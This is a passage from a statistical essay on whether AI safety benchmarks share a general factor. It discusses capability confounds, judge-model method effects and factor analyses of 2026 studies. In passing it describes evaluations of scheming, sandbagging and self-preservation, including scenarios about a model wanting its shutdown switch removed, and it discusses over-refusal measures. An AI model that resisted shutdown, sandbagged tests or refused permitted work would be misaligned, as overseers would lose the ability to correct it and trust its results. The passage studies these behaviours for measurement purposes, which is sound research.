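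The six benchmarks that correlate with the safety dimension at 0.84 or more are all about harmful requests and jailbreaks, so a narrower label, such as "refusing harmful requests", might be better. Ai2 warns that the dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks, and that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

### Discriminant tests

Another approach is to check whether scores on a safety test correlate more strongly with scores on other safety tests than with scores on ability tests. Tests of the same concept should agree, which psychologists call convergent validity, and tests of different concepts should agree less, which they call discriminant validity.

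*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks without ceiling effects or formatting problems. To test whether a benchmark has the wrong label, it took the absolute value of the benchmark's average correlation with benchmarks of the suspected concept and subtracted the absolute value of its average correlation with benchmarks that share its label. A positive difference is evidence that the benchmark should be relabelled.

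BBQ accuracy was closer to reasoning than to bias, with a difference of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question illustrates a possible reason. In it, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, was closer to knowledge, with a difference of 0.14. Models read details about a person, including race and sex, and guess whether that person earns more than $50,000. They score lower when their guesses differ more between groups, so a model that knows more about real inequality may do worse.

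One weakness of this test is that bias benchmarks correlate poorly with one another, so even a moderate correlation with reasoning can exceed the average correlation among them. The result for BBQ may therefore partly reflect how loose the category of "bias" is. But the test doesn't always favour capability. For OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, the differences were between −0.62 and −0.52, strongly favouring its existing label. The BBQ finding also agrees with Ai2's, which came from a different method.

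Desai and colleagues also compared how well they could predict individual held-out answers to two benchmarks using a separate ability for each or a single shared one. They measured this by the chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one. Using separate abilities raised that chance by 0.012 on average for two ability benchmarks, and also by 0.012 for an ethics benchmark paired with an ability benchmark. For refusal paired with over-refusal, the gain was 0.062. Combining an ethics benchmark with an ability benchmark therefore worsens prediction about as much as combining two ability benchmarks.

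Desai and colleagues acknowledge that none of these comparisons removes the effect of general capability. They suggest subtracting the first principal component of all the benchmarks from each score. That could also remove part of a real safety factor, because the safety benchmarks would help define the component. It seems safer to build the component from capability benchmarks alone, as Ren and colleagues did.

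### When safety training changes capability scores

All these adjustments assume that capability affects safety scores and not the other way round. If safety training also changes capability scores, holding capability fixed can remove a real safety factor or create a false one.

Suppose that a safety factor produces a correlation of 0.49 between two safety tests, and capability affects neither test. If the training behind the factor also lowers capability, so that the factor correlates with capability scores at −0.7, each test will correlate with capability at −0.49. Controlling for capability then reduces the correlation between the tests to (0.49 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24) = 0.33, which removes about a third of a relationship that capability did not cause.

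Suppose developers train for refusal and honesty independently, so the two scores are uncorrelated, but both kinds of training lower capability. If each score correlates with capability at −0.4, the partial correlation between them, controlling for capability, is −0.16/0.84, or −0.19. Among equally capable models, those that lost more capability to refusal training tend to have lost less to honesty training, which looks like a trade-off. If one kind of training lowered capability and the other raised it equally, controlling for capability would instead create a spurious correlation of +0.19.

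*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) explains such cases with causal graphs. Controlling for a common cause removes bias. Controlling for a variable on the path from cause to effect blocks part of the effect, and controlling for a shared consequence of two variables can create a relationship between them. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* argues that researchers should defend a causal structure before choosing controls, because a bad control can give a worse estimate than no control.

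There is direct evidence that safety training can lower capability scores. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples of harmful questions. They used two data sets, one with brief, fixed reasoning before each refusal and one from SafeChain with long reasoning.

| Version of s1.1-32B | GPQA accuracy | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
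|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| After training with brief refusals | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| After training with SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% |

The loss of accuracy varied a lot between models. SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by only one point in a second reasoning model, but by eight points in a third, which became no safer. Part of the large loss from brief refusals may come from teaching the model to think less. The training that improved s1.1-32B's reasoning also made it less safe, since the ordinary model it was made from had given harmful answers to only 16.7% of the harmful questions.

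Newer methods may avoid the safety tax, which *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it, or zero if there is no drop. The method removes the part of a safety-improving parameter change that conflicts with the change that would improve reasoning. *SAVeR²* reports better safety without a loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. If safety training lowers reasoning performance in some developers' models but not in others', no single correction for capability will be right for all of them.

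A better control is one that safety training can't change, such as the base model's ability scores or the amount of computation used to train it. Ren and colleagues estimated training computation for 21 of their 26 chat models. TruthfulQA correlated with it at 0.83, about the same as with capability. The three jailbreak tests had weaker correlations with computation (−0.09 to −0.23) than with capability (−0.28 to −0.43). This could be because training against jailbreaks lowered some models' ability scores, but with so few models the difference could also be chance. Computation is only a rough guide to capability, so adjusting for it leaves some confounding. An analyst can run both adjustments and be more confident in a safety correlation that remains after each.

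## Ruling out shared scoring methods

Adjusting for capability does not remove correlations caused by shared scoring methods. Petrova and Burden, for example, used a single judge model, and many suites use the same rubric or answer format for several metrics.

To see how a shared scoring method produces a factor, write each score as

x = λT + μM + ε

Here T is the behaviour the metric is meant to measure, and λ is the metric's loading on that behaviour. M is the extra credit the scoring method gives a particular model, and μ is the method loading. Suppose four behaviours are unrelated, but one judge grades them all, with a method loading of 0.6 for each score. Every pair of scores then correlates at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. All the tetrad products equal 0.13, so a one-factor model fits perfectly. The first principal component explains 52% of the variance, even though the factor reflects only the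 judge's preferences.

A judge's preferences can create a shared factor only if they favor some models over others. A judge that takes ten points off every model lowers the average score but doesn't change the correlations. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges of answer accuracy and found that switching judges could change leniency by 56.1 percentage points. That would invalidate a comparison between two studies with different judges, but it wouldn't create a factor if every model's scores shifted equally.

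Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the part that does differ between models, using 350,000 judgments of answers to general chat benchmarks. If a single judge graded unlimited questions, the share of the variance in scores that reflects the systems themselves would approach

σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ)

where σ²ₛ is the variance between systems and σ²ₛⱼ is the variance from judges favouring different systems. For six current judges, this limit was 0.80 on MT-Bench and between 0.83 and 0.93 on three other sets of questions. So between 7% and 20% of the variance would belong to the judge, however many questions the researcher added. If a judge's preferences carried over fully from one test to another, two tests of unrelated behaviours would correlate at about 0.07 to 0.20. The figure for MT-Bench doubles to 0.40 with a wider panel of nine judges, which includes a deliberately weak one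 and an outdated one.

A judge may also fail to separate the criteria it scores. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judge models rate answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. Some of this correlation may be real, since models that give correct answers probably also give complete ones. Asking for one criterion at a time changed the raw scores a lot but preserved the ranking of the models, so the high correlations don't seem to come from scoring everything in one pass. But because each correlation comes from a single judge's scores, we can't tell how much of it is real.

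### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists found the same problem with human raters and call it the halo effect. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that showing this effect clearly requires several traits and several methods. If two tests use the same method, a high correlation between them could come from similar traits or from the shared method. They proposed measuring every trait by every method and putting all the correlations in one matrix.

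Here is an invented example with two behaviours, honesty and refusal, and two methods, a judge model and human raters. Every score loads 0.7 on its behaviour and 0.6 on its method. The two behaviours correlate at 0.3, and the methods are unrelated.

| | Honesty, judge | Refusal, judge | Honesty, humans | Refusal, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, judge | (0.85) | | | |
| Refusal, judge | 0.51 | (0.85) | | |
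| Honesty, humans | 0.49 | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
| Refusal, humans | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.51 | (0.85) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities. The other entries come in three kinds:

- **Same behaviour, different methods:** 0.7² = 0.49.
- **Different behaviours, same method:** 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.6² = 0.51.
- **Different behaviours, different methods:** 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.15.

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Scores for the same behaviour should agree across methods, and here they correlate at 0.49. That correlation should exceed the one between scores that share neither behaviour nor method, which is only 0.15. It should also exceed the correlation between different behaviours scored by the same method, but that is slightly higher, at 0.51, so the method matters about as much as the behaviour. Finally, the pattern of correlations between behaviours should be the same for every method, which takes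 at least three behaviours to check.

These requirements test whether honesty and refusal are distinct, but someone testing for a general factor wants to know whether they are related. The most useful entry for that is 0.15, the only correlation between the two behaviours that a shared method can't inflate. A researcher with only the judge's scores would see 0.51 and might report a general factor. Dividing 0.147 (the unrounded 0.15) by 0.49 recovers the true correlation of 0.3. Subtracting 0.147 from 0.507 (the unrounded 0.51) gives 0.36, the contribution of the shared method.

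A data set that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed shows how large this contribution can be. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and ratings of the four traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. The first principal component of the ratings would have explained about 78% of the variance, and a researcher could easily have named it "good character". But each rating correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The word-association test was unreliable, which lowers these correlations, but correcting for unreliability in both measures would not raise any of them above 0.3.

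Calculating the true correlation this way assumes that the methods are independent. If the second method were another judge model whose preferences correlated at 0.5 with the first judge's, every correlation between methods would rise by 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18. The same division would then give 0.327/0.67 = 0.49 instead of 0.3.

Judge models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes nine judges equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. The 0.39 can't be entered directly in the matrix, because it measures correlation across questions and the task isn't a safety test. But it suggests that switching from one judge model to another only partly changes the method.

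### Method factors in a confirmatory model

In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst can model the scoring methods directly. Each score loads on a factor for its behaviour and a factor for its method, as in the equation for x above. Behaviour factors may correlate with each other, and so may method factors, but behaviour factors don't correlate with method factors.

Two behaviours and two methods are too few to fit such a model, because six correlations aren't enough to estimate eight loadings and two correlations between factors. Three behaviours and three methods give 36 correlations and 24 unknowns, leaving 12 degrees of freedom. To test for a general factor, the analyst adds one above the behaviour factors, as in the higher-order model. This again requires at least four behaviours.

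The full model often fails in practice. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, note that the software frequently finds no solution or returns negative variances, even on simulated data that fit the model by construction. There are several simpler versions:

- Forbid correlations between the method factors. This is reasonable for a judge model and a multiple-choice test, but not for two judge models.
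- Drop the method factors and let the ε terms of scores with the same method correlate.
- Leave out one method's factor, so that this method becomes the reference. The behaviour factors then represent what the reference method measures, and the remaining method factors show how other methods depart from it.

Experts haven't agreed on which version is best. Human ratings seem a natural reference for safety scores. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) similarly describes a panel of judge models as measuring true quality plus a shared error.

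Marsh and colleagues recommend estimating the correlations between error-free scores and then testing Campbell and Fiske's requirements on those correlations. This avoids the method factors but needs several indicators for each combination of behaviour and method, which could come from splitting each benchmark's questions into parts. Their example has data from 18,047 people, but a panel of a few dozen language models is far too small for most of these techniques. A small panel is still enough to compare the three kinds of correlation.

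### Crossing prompts with scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) applied this approach to five benchmarks of harmful requests. They split each benchmark into a set of prompts and a scorer, which includes the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for calling an answer unsafe. They then used every scorer to grade 13 open-source models' answers to every set of prompts. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers graded that same answer, so the differences between scorers can't come from random variation in the models' answers.

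Swapping the scorer changed the results more than swapping the prompts. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 across scorers with the prompts fixed, and 0.099 across sets of prompts with the scorer fixed. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05), but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because the sample is small. In the most extreme case, the ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked 97% of answers to that benchmark's prompts as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer, which checks for specific harmful details, marked about 12% of the same answers as unsafe.

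Much of this variation may come from some scorers being uniformly harsher than others, which doesn't affect correlations. Rankings are more relevant to a factor analysis, and they were stable only at the extremes. Gemma-2 always ranked among the three safest models, but a model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places. These rankings leave out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which hardly distinguished between models. The study may also understate the effect of changing judges, since three of the five scorers used the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, with different instructions.

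Khan and Hadfield-Menell then treated types of harm as traits and benchmarks as methods. For each type of harm, they measured how well different benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models and compared this with how well that type correlated with other types on the same benchmark.

| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
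| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The first number is larger for only four of the ten types, and never by more than 0.03. A strong general factor would produce a similar pattern. If one tendency to refuse governed every type of harm and the scoring method had no effect, the two columns would be about equal. In the first six rows, both numbers are close to 0.8, which fits a general tendency at least as well as a method effect. Correlations between different harms on different benchmarks would help distinguish the two explanations, because they should also be near 0.8 if the tendency is real.

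The last three rows are different. A model's ranking on privacy depends much more on which benchmark the evaluator picks than on whether the prompts concern privacy or some other harm. A factor analysis of a single benchmark would not show this, since privacy would load heavily on the general factor. But the scorers may not be the only cause, because Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the types by name, and "privacy" can cover different things in two benchmarks.

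They describe this part of the study as exploratory, and 13 models are too few for much more than that. For a single pair of benchmarks, a correlation of 0.842 would have a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.95, so the gap between 0.842 and 0.813 is too small to be meaningful. A correlation of 0.290 would have an interval from −0.31 to 0.73. Averaging over several pairs helps only a little because the same 13 models appear in all of them. Three of those models were edited to remove refusals, which widens the range of scores and probably raises most of the correlations. The design also can't show whether the scorers differ because of the judge model, the instructions or the threshold.

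### Answer formats

Desai and colleagues used 53 models to test whether benchmarks correlate because they measure the same concept or because they share a format. The benchmarks covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and came in three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference exactly, and free answers that a judge model grades. The researchers regressed the correlation between each pair of benchmarks on whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. When the regression distinguished only between judge-graded benchmarks and all others, the coefficient was 0.526 for shared format and −0.058 for shared concept.

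These results probably overstate the effect of format. None of the judge-graded benchmarks measures reasoning or comprehension, so any two that share a judge are also both safety tests. Most of the other pairs are ability tests, which correlate because of general capability. The regression therefore can't fully separate the effect of judge grading from the effect of testing safety. One exception is a multiple-choice version of a refusal benchmark, which clustered with other multiple-choice tests and not with the judge-graded refusal tests. This could also be because picking the safe option from a list takes more knowledge and less willingness to refuse.

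Desai and colleagues also regraded four benchmarks with a second judge model, and the gap between the two coefficients stayed at 0.58. The result doesn't depend on one judge's biases, but regrading would not have removed the effect of biases that both judges share.

Their comparison of bias benchmarks is cleaner, because several of those measure both race and gender bias. If the scores reflected two distinct biases, gender bias on one benchmark should correlate more strongly with gender bias on another than with race bias on the same benchmark. The opposite happened, and the average correlation was 0.72 higher within benchmarks than between them. A correlation between race and gender bias on one benchmark is therefore very little evidence about whether the two are correlated in general.

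The most direct check is to ask the same questions in two formats, as *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) did with five models. Removing the answer options raised the safety score by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy. It also changed the models' ranking on the sycophancy test, where GPT-5.2 did best with multiple choice and Claude Opus 4.6 with free answers. A judge graded the free answers and software extracted the multiple-choice ones, so the changes reflect both the format and the scoring.

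### Scaffolds and the generalizability coefficient

Gringras's main experiment varied another part of the method, the scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools, has a second copy criticise its answer, or divides a task into parts. Six models took four safety benchmarks without a scaffold and with each of three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored answers.

Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than a percentage point. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into smaller ones and combines the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, but its effect varied widely between models. On the sycophancy test, Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. If researchers ran every safety test through one such scaffold, it could lower a model's scores on several tests at once, and those tests would correlate because of the scaffold.

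To summarise how well an average safety score carries over to other conditions, Gringras used generalizability theory. This is a branch of educational measurement that divides the variance in scores by source. For m models, s scaffolds and b benchmarks, with four scaffolds and four benchmarks, the generalizability coefficient is

G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₛ/4 + σ²ₘᵦ/4 + σ²ₘₛᵦ/16)

The numerator is the variance between models that would remain after averaging over all possible scaffolds and benchmarks. The other terms measure how much a model's relative position depends on the scaffold, on the benchmark, and on the combination of the two (together with noise). G is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' average scores in this study and their averages on four new scaffolds and four new benchmarks. It is 1 if the order of the models never changes, and 0 if the average doesn't predict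 scores under new conditions.

Gringras estimated G at 0.251. The variance between models was about 0.00069, or a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. The remaining variance terms add up to about 0.0021, or a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds affected the average more than real differences between models did. Most of the remaining variance came from the benchmarks.

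However, the 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879. At the bottom of that range a composite safety score would be worthless, and at the top it would be good enough for most purposes. The interval is so wide because the calculation uses only five models (the sixth lacked valid scores on one benchmark), and 60,000 answers can't make up for that. Gringras computed it by drawing five models at random with replacement, and such a draw contains only 3.4 different models on average. The estimate also depends heavily on which data go in:

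| Data | G | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.88 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |
| Before excluding faulty records | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
| With the sixth model | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |

Gringras reasonably concludes that the data don't support basing deployment decisions on one composite score. But the data don't count against a general safety factor. A high G wouldn't establish one either, because when benchmarks are the only source of variation, G equals Cronbach's alpha on unstandardised scores. Alpha can be high even when the tests measure two unrelated things.

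### A crossed design for a new study

A new study should measure at least four behaviours, each by the same three methods. For example, it could use multiple-choice questions or code that checks what an agent did, free answers that judge models grade, and free answers that people grade. This gives 12 scores for each model and 66 correlations:

| Kind of correlation | Number | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
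| Same behaviour, different methods | 12 | Whether the methods agree on each behaviour |
| Different behaviours, same method | 18 | A general factor and method effects mixed together |
| Different behaviours, different methods | 36 | A general factor, if the methods are independent |

The case for a general factor should rest on the 36 correlations across different scoring methods. If the 18 correlations within the same method are much higher, the difference estimates how much the shared methods contribute.

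The researchers should save every free answer and have all the scorers grade the same ones, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell did. They should also repeat part of the study with a second scaffold. They could also consider pairwise grading, in which the judge picks the better of two answers. Anand found that this almost eliminated the variance from judges favouring different systems. However, the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often, so each pair has to appear in both orders.

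At least two judge models from different developers should grade everything. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) barred judges from grading models from their own developer. This prevents favouritism, but if one judge is harsher than the others, its developer's models avoid its lower grades on every behaviour, which can itself create a factor. Having every judge grade every model, then repeating the analysis without the own-developer grades, would reveal both problems. That study treated human ratings as the main standard, which seems right, but people rated only 300 answers, or about 12 per model, and a factor analysis would need many more.

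If the researchers have only a few dozen AI models, they should compare the averages of the three kinds of correlation and get confidence intervals by resampling developers, keeping each developer's models together. They could also fit the method factors if they had several hundred independent AI models. The factor model in which the four behaviours correlate freely has 33 degrees of freedom, and the one in which a general factor explains those correlations has 35.

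Researchers who have already published a general factor can run a smaller version of this check by regrading their saved answers with a second judge, then correlating the first judge's honesty scores with the second judge's refusal scores. If that correlation is far lower than the one they published, much of their factor came from the judge.

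## What factor analyses of safety benchmarks have found

Studies of safety scores published in 2026 disagree even more than the capability studies do. Their findings include one factor, at least two factors, and no factor. The studies also use different tests, scorers and models, so some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measured safety rather than how models behave.

### One factor behind 37 behaviours

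Petrova and Burden made the strongest case for a single factor in February 2026. They assembled 904 scenarios testing 37 behaviours in six groups: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming (covertly pursuing one's own goals). Many scenarios put the model under pressure over several turns. In one, a user wants help pitching a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user points out that Uber lost money too, and then appeals to their own record as a founder. Claude Opus 4.5 graded every conversation from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary).

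Across 24 models, 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and the average correlation was 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second explained 7.8%. The first eigenvalue was 22.28, above the threshold of 5.34 from random data, and no other eigenvalue exceeded its threshold. Cronbach's alpha was 0.978. Behaviours that look different had high loadings, including avoiding strategic deception (0.96), resisting long-term sabotage (0.93), protecting privacy (0.93) and not flattering the user (0.89).

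Petrova and Burden argue that the structure is robust because several indicators agree. But most of these indicators restate the average correlation. With 37 behaviours and an average of 0.54,

α = 37 × 0.54/(1 + 36 × 0.54) = 19.98/20.44 = 0.9775

which matches the published alpha to within rounding. The same average guarantees the first component at least 20.44/37, or 55%, of the variance. So alpha, most of the 60.2% and the mostly positive correlations amount to one finding, that the behaviours correlate fairly strongly.

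Parallel analysis provides separate but weak evidence against a second factor. In random data with 24 models and 37 behaviours, the threshold for the second eigenvalue is about 4.5. Suppose that two factors each governed half the behaviours, with communalities of 0.6. The second eigenvalue would typically pass 4.5 only if the factors correlated at less than about 0.7. The observed second eigenvalue was 2.9 (7.8% of 37), which is about what two such factors correlating at 0.85 would produce. A single factor with the published loadings would also produce a second eigenvalue of around 2.5 by chance, so the observed value doesn't clearly distinguish one factor from two highly correlated ones.

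The published loadings also allow a rough check of the product rule. Goal stability and avoiding coercive persuasion have loadings of 0.894 and 0.907, so they should correlate at 0.81. They correlate at 0.93, the largest gap among the five highest correlations. A gap that size implies that their ε terms correlate at about 0.62. With 24 models and 666 pairs of behaviours, chance would produce about one correlation that large. These correlations are therefore consistent with the one-factor model, but the check covers only a handful of pairs.

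### What the single factor might be

The overall scores differ mainly between developers. The three Claude models scored between 4.33 and 4.66, and the three Mistral models between 2.92 and 3.16. Differences between the nine developers account for an estimated 78% of the variance in the published scores of all 24 models, after allowing for chance. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the correlations could come from developers applying similar training across many goals. If the individual behaviours cluster by developer as strongly as the overall score does, the 24 models are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

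Capability might also explain the factor. The factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 19 models, with a 95% interval from about 0.40 to 0.88, so capability could share anything from 16% to 78% of the factor's variance. If the correlation is 0.72 and capability affects behaviours only through the factor, holding capability fixed would lower the average correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.36, leaving a weaker general factor.

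The third concern is the reliance on a single judge. Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 conversations, and their average ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.84. But the people and the judge agreed much less on which specific failures had occurred, with an F1 of only 0.11. This could happen if the judge forms an overall impression of an answer and then picks reasons to match. Such an impression would also influence the judge's scores across different behaviours.

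Two other judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, regraded about 450 conversations. Their scores correlated with the original judge's at 0.77 and 0.72, and all three judges preferred Claude models by similar margins. This is good evidence against favouritism but weaker evidence about the factor, because 24 models and 37 behaviours give 888 averages to check, and the regraded sample has only about one conversation for every two averages.

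The list of behaviours may also inflate the factor, because it contains near-duplicates. It includes both "privacy" and "privacy protection", and both "long-horizon sabotage" and "long-horizon sabotage resistance". Deception appears in several entries.

#### The behaviours that barely load

Seven of the 37 behaviours have loadings below 0.5 in size, so the component accounts for less than a quarter of the variance in each. Some of these loadings are low because scores were close to the maximum and had little room to vary. Scores for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and for behaving well when aware of being tested both averaged 4.83 out of 5, and their loadings were 0.23 and 0.37.

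Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading, −0.113. Its scenarios test, for example, whether the model would want people to remove a switch that can shut it down. Petrova and Burden suggest that there may be a real tension, because an agent has to persist with its goals to be useful but accept interruption to be controllable. They also say that models high on the general factor show less self-preservation. But a score of 5 on their rubric means that the model supports human control, so the negative loading, taken literally, would mean that models with better scores overall were slightly worse at accepting shutdown.

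With 24 models, though, the 95% interval for the −0.113 loading runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so the sign is uncertain and a strong positive loading is unlikely. An evaluator who used a few behaviours as proxies for the rest would still need the shutdown tests, because the other scores hardly predict their results.

### Several factors behind eight benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, from August 2026, has the best evidence that there are several factors. Its factor analysis covers the estimated abilities of 134 models on eight existing benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%.

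Sampling error can't explain such a poor fit. A one-factor model of eight tests has 20 degrees of freedom, so an RMSEA of 0.32 with 134 AI models implies a χ² of roughly 290. If similarities within model families made the 134 equivalent to only 45 independent models, χ² would still be about 97, and it would exceed 31 only 5% of the time if the one-factor model were correct. The scoring direction of the over-refusal benchmark doesn't explain the poor fit either, because reversing a score leaves the fit unchanged.

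The three factors are as follows. The last column gives the scoring method for each benchmark.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure for the first, a classifier for the second |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

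Refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm and at 0.01 with truthfulness. Some pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated. AHB, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at −0.56 with TruthfulQA. The average correlation among all eight benchmarks, each scored so that higher is better, was 0.10, compared with 0.54 for Petrova and Burden's behaviours.

#### The check on individual questions

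The main analysis assumes that each question depends only on the ability its own benchmark measures. If a question rewards both refusing and telling the truth, for example, the benchmark's ability estimate would blend the two abilities and could distort the factors.

To check this, the researchers fitted all 5,055 questions together and let every question depend on any of the dimensions. They compared models with one to four dimensions by how well each predicted the answers of language models left out of the fitting. Adding a second dimension improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. The loadings, averaged by benchmark, also had the same structure as in the main analysis. Even with one dimension, HarmBench (0.92) and SORRY-Bench (0.90) had positive loadings and OR-Bench-Hard (−0.64) had a negative one.

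This check makes it unlikely that the two-stage method created the extra factors. But it uses the same language models and scoring, so it can't rule out problems with either.

#### Three kinds of safety or three kinds of scoring

The factors line up closely with the scoring methods. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, but only the three that use language models as judges shared a factor. That factor also included OR-Bench-Hard, which uses a language model as judge too. Of the other two refusal benchmarks, AdvBench shared a factor with Health-ORSC, the only other benchmark scored by searching for set phrases, and Do-Not-Answer, which uses a classifier, shared one with TruthfulQA.

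Scoring refusals by searching for phrases could create a factor, because a model that declines in its own words, without a stock apology, would look unsafe on every benchmark scored that way. The contextual harm factor is based on just two benchmarks, which share this weakness and correlate at a moderate 0.58, so it may be a method effect. Regrading the saved answers to AdvBench with HarmBench's judge would test this.

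Differences in scoring are a less convincing explanation for the gap between refusal and truthfulness. Using different scorers can weaken a correlation between two behaviours, but it probably wouldn't turn a strong positive correlation into −0.56. The two truthfulness benchmarks also used different scorers, so a shared scoring method can't easily explain why they correlate with each other.

This is one reason to trust "at least two factors" more than "exactly three". Another is that some statistical criteria favour three factors and others favour two.

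The second factor, truthfulness, might partly reflect knowledge rather than a separate kind of safety. Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores correlated at 0.81 with general capability, and none of the eight benchmarks here measures capability separately. The correlation may differ for these models, since Ren and colleagues used a different set. Adding a few ability tests to the analysis would show how much of the truthfulness factor is independent of capability.

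### One dimension within refusal

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (May 2026) concludes that safety is mainly one-dimensional. Its main data come from MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. The researchers collected ten answers to each prompt in each language from each of 61 model configurations, about 1.9 million in all, and used GPT-5.2 to grade them. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, above the ratio of 3 that they required for a single dimension.

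They also report a Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin value of 0.942. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high when correlations are spread widely among the variables rather than confined to isolated pairs. The reported value indicates that the data suit factor analysis, but it doesn't show that there is only one factor, because data with two clear factors can also score highly.

The 61 configurations come from 16 base models in five families, each run at up to four settings for the randomness of its answers. Estimated ability differed by 0.044 on average between configurations of the same base model, compared with 0.465 between configurations of different models, even in pairs chosen for having similar overall failure rates. The settings therefore add very little independent information, so 16 is a better estimate of the sample size than 61.

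The result was also weaker on a second benchmark, XSafety, which covers some different kinds of harm and attack. The ratio of eigenvalues was 3.31, and the researchers call the evidence for a single dimension borderline.

Even within MultiJail, models differed in more than their overall strictness. For each configuration, the researchers ranked the 18 categories of harm by how often it answered safely. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.465, equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.46 between pairs of rankings. If models differed only in a single ability, their rankings would be much the same, apart from effects of question discrimination and noise.

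Safety also varied by language. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones, while GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Describing this required a separate adjustment for each model in each language, in addition to the model's general ability.

One dimension clearly dominates MultiJail, which is compatible with the several factors found across eight benchmarks because MultiJail contains only harmful requests. It can't reveal a separate factor for truthfulness or show that strict models also refuse harmless requests. Its result fits the strong correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and Ai2's finding that tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks share one dimension. "Refusal of harmful requests" would be a better label for that dimension than "safety".

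### Benchmarks that share a label

If a general safety factor exists, models should at least rank similarly on benchmarks that test the same kind of safety. Desai and colleagues checked this in September 2026 by correlating models' rankings on benchmarks with the same label, such as reasoning, refusal or bias.

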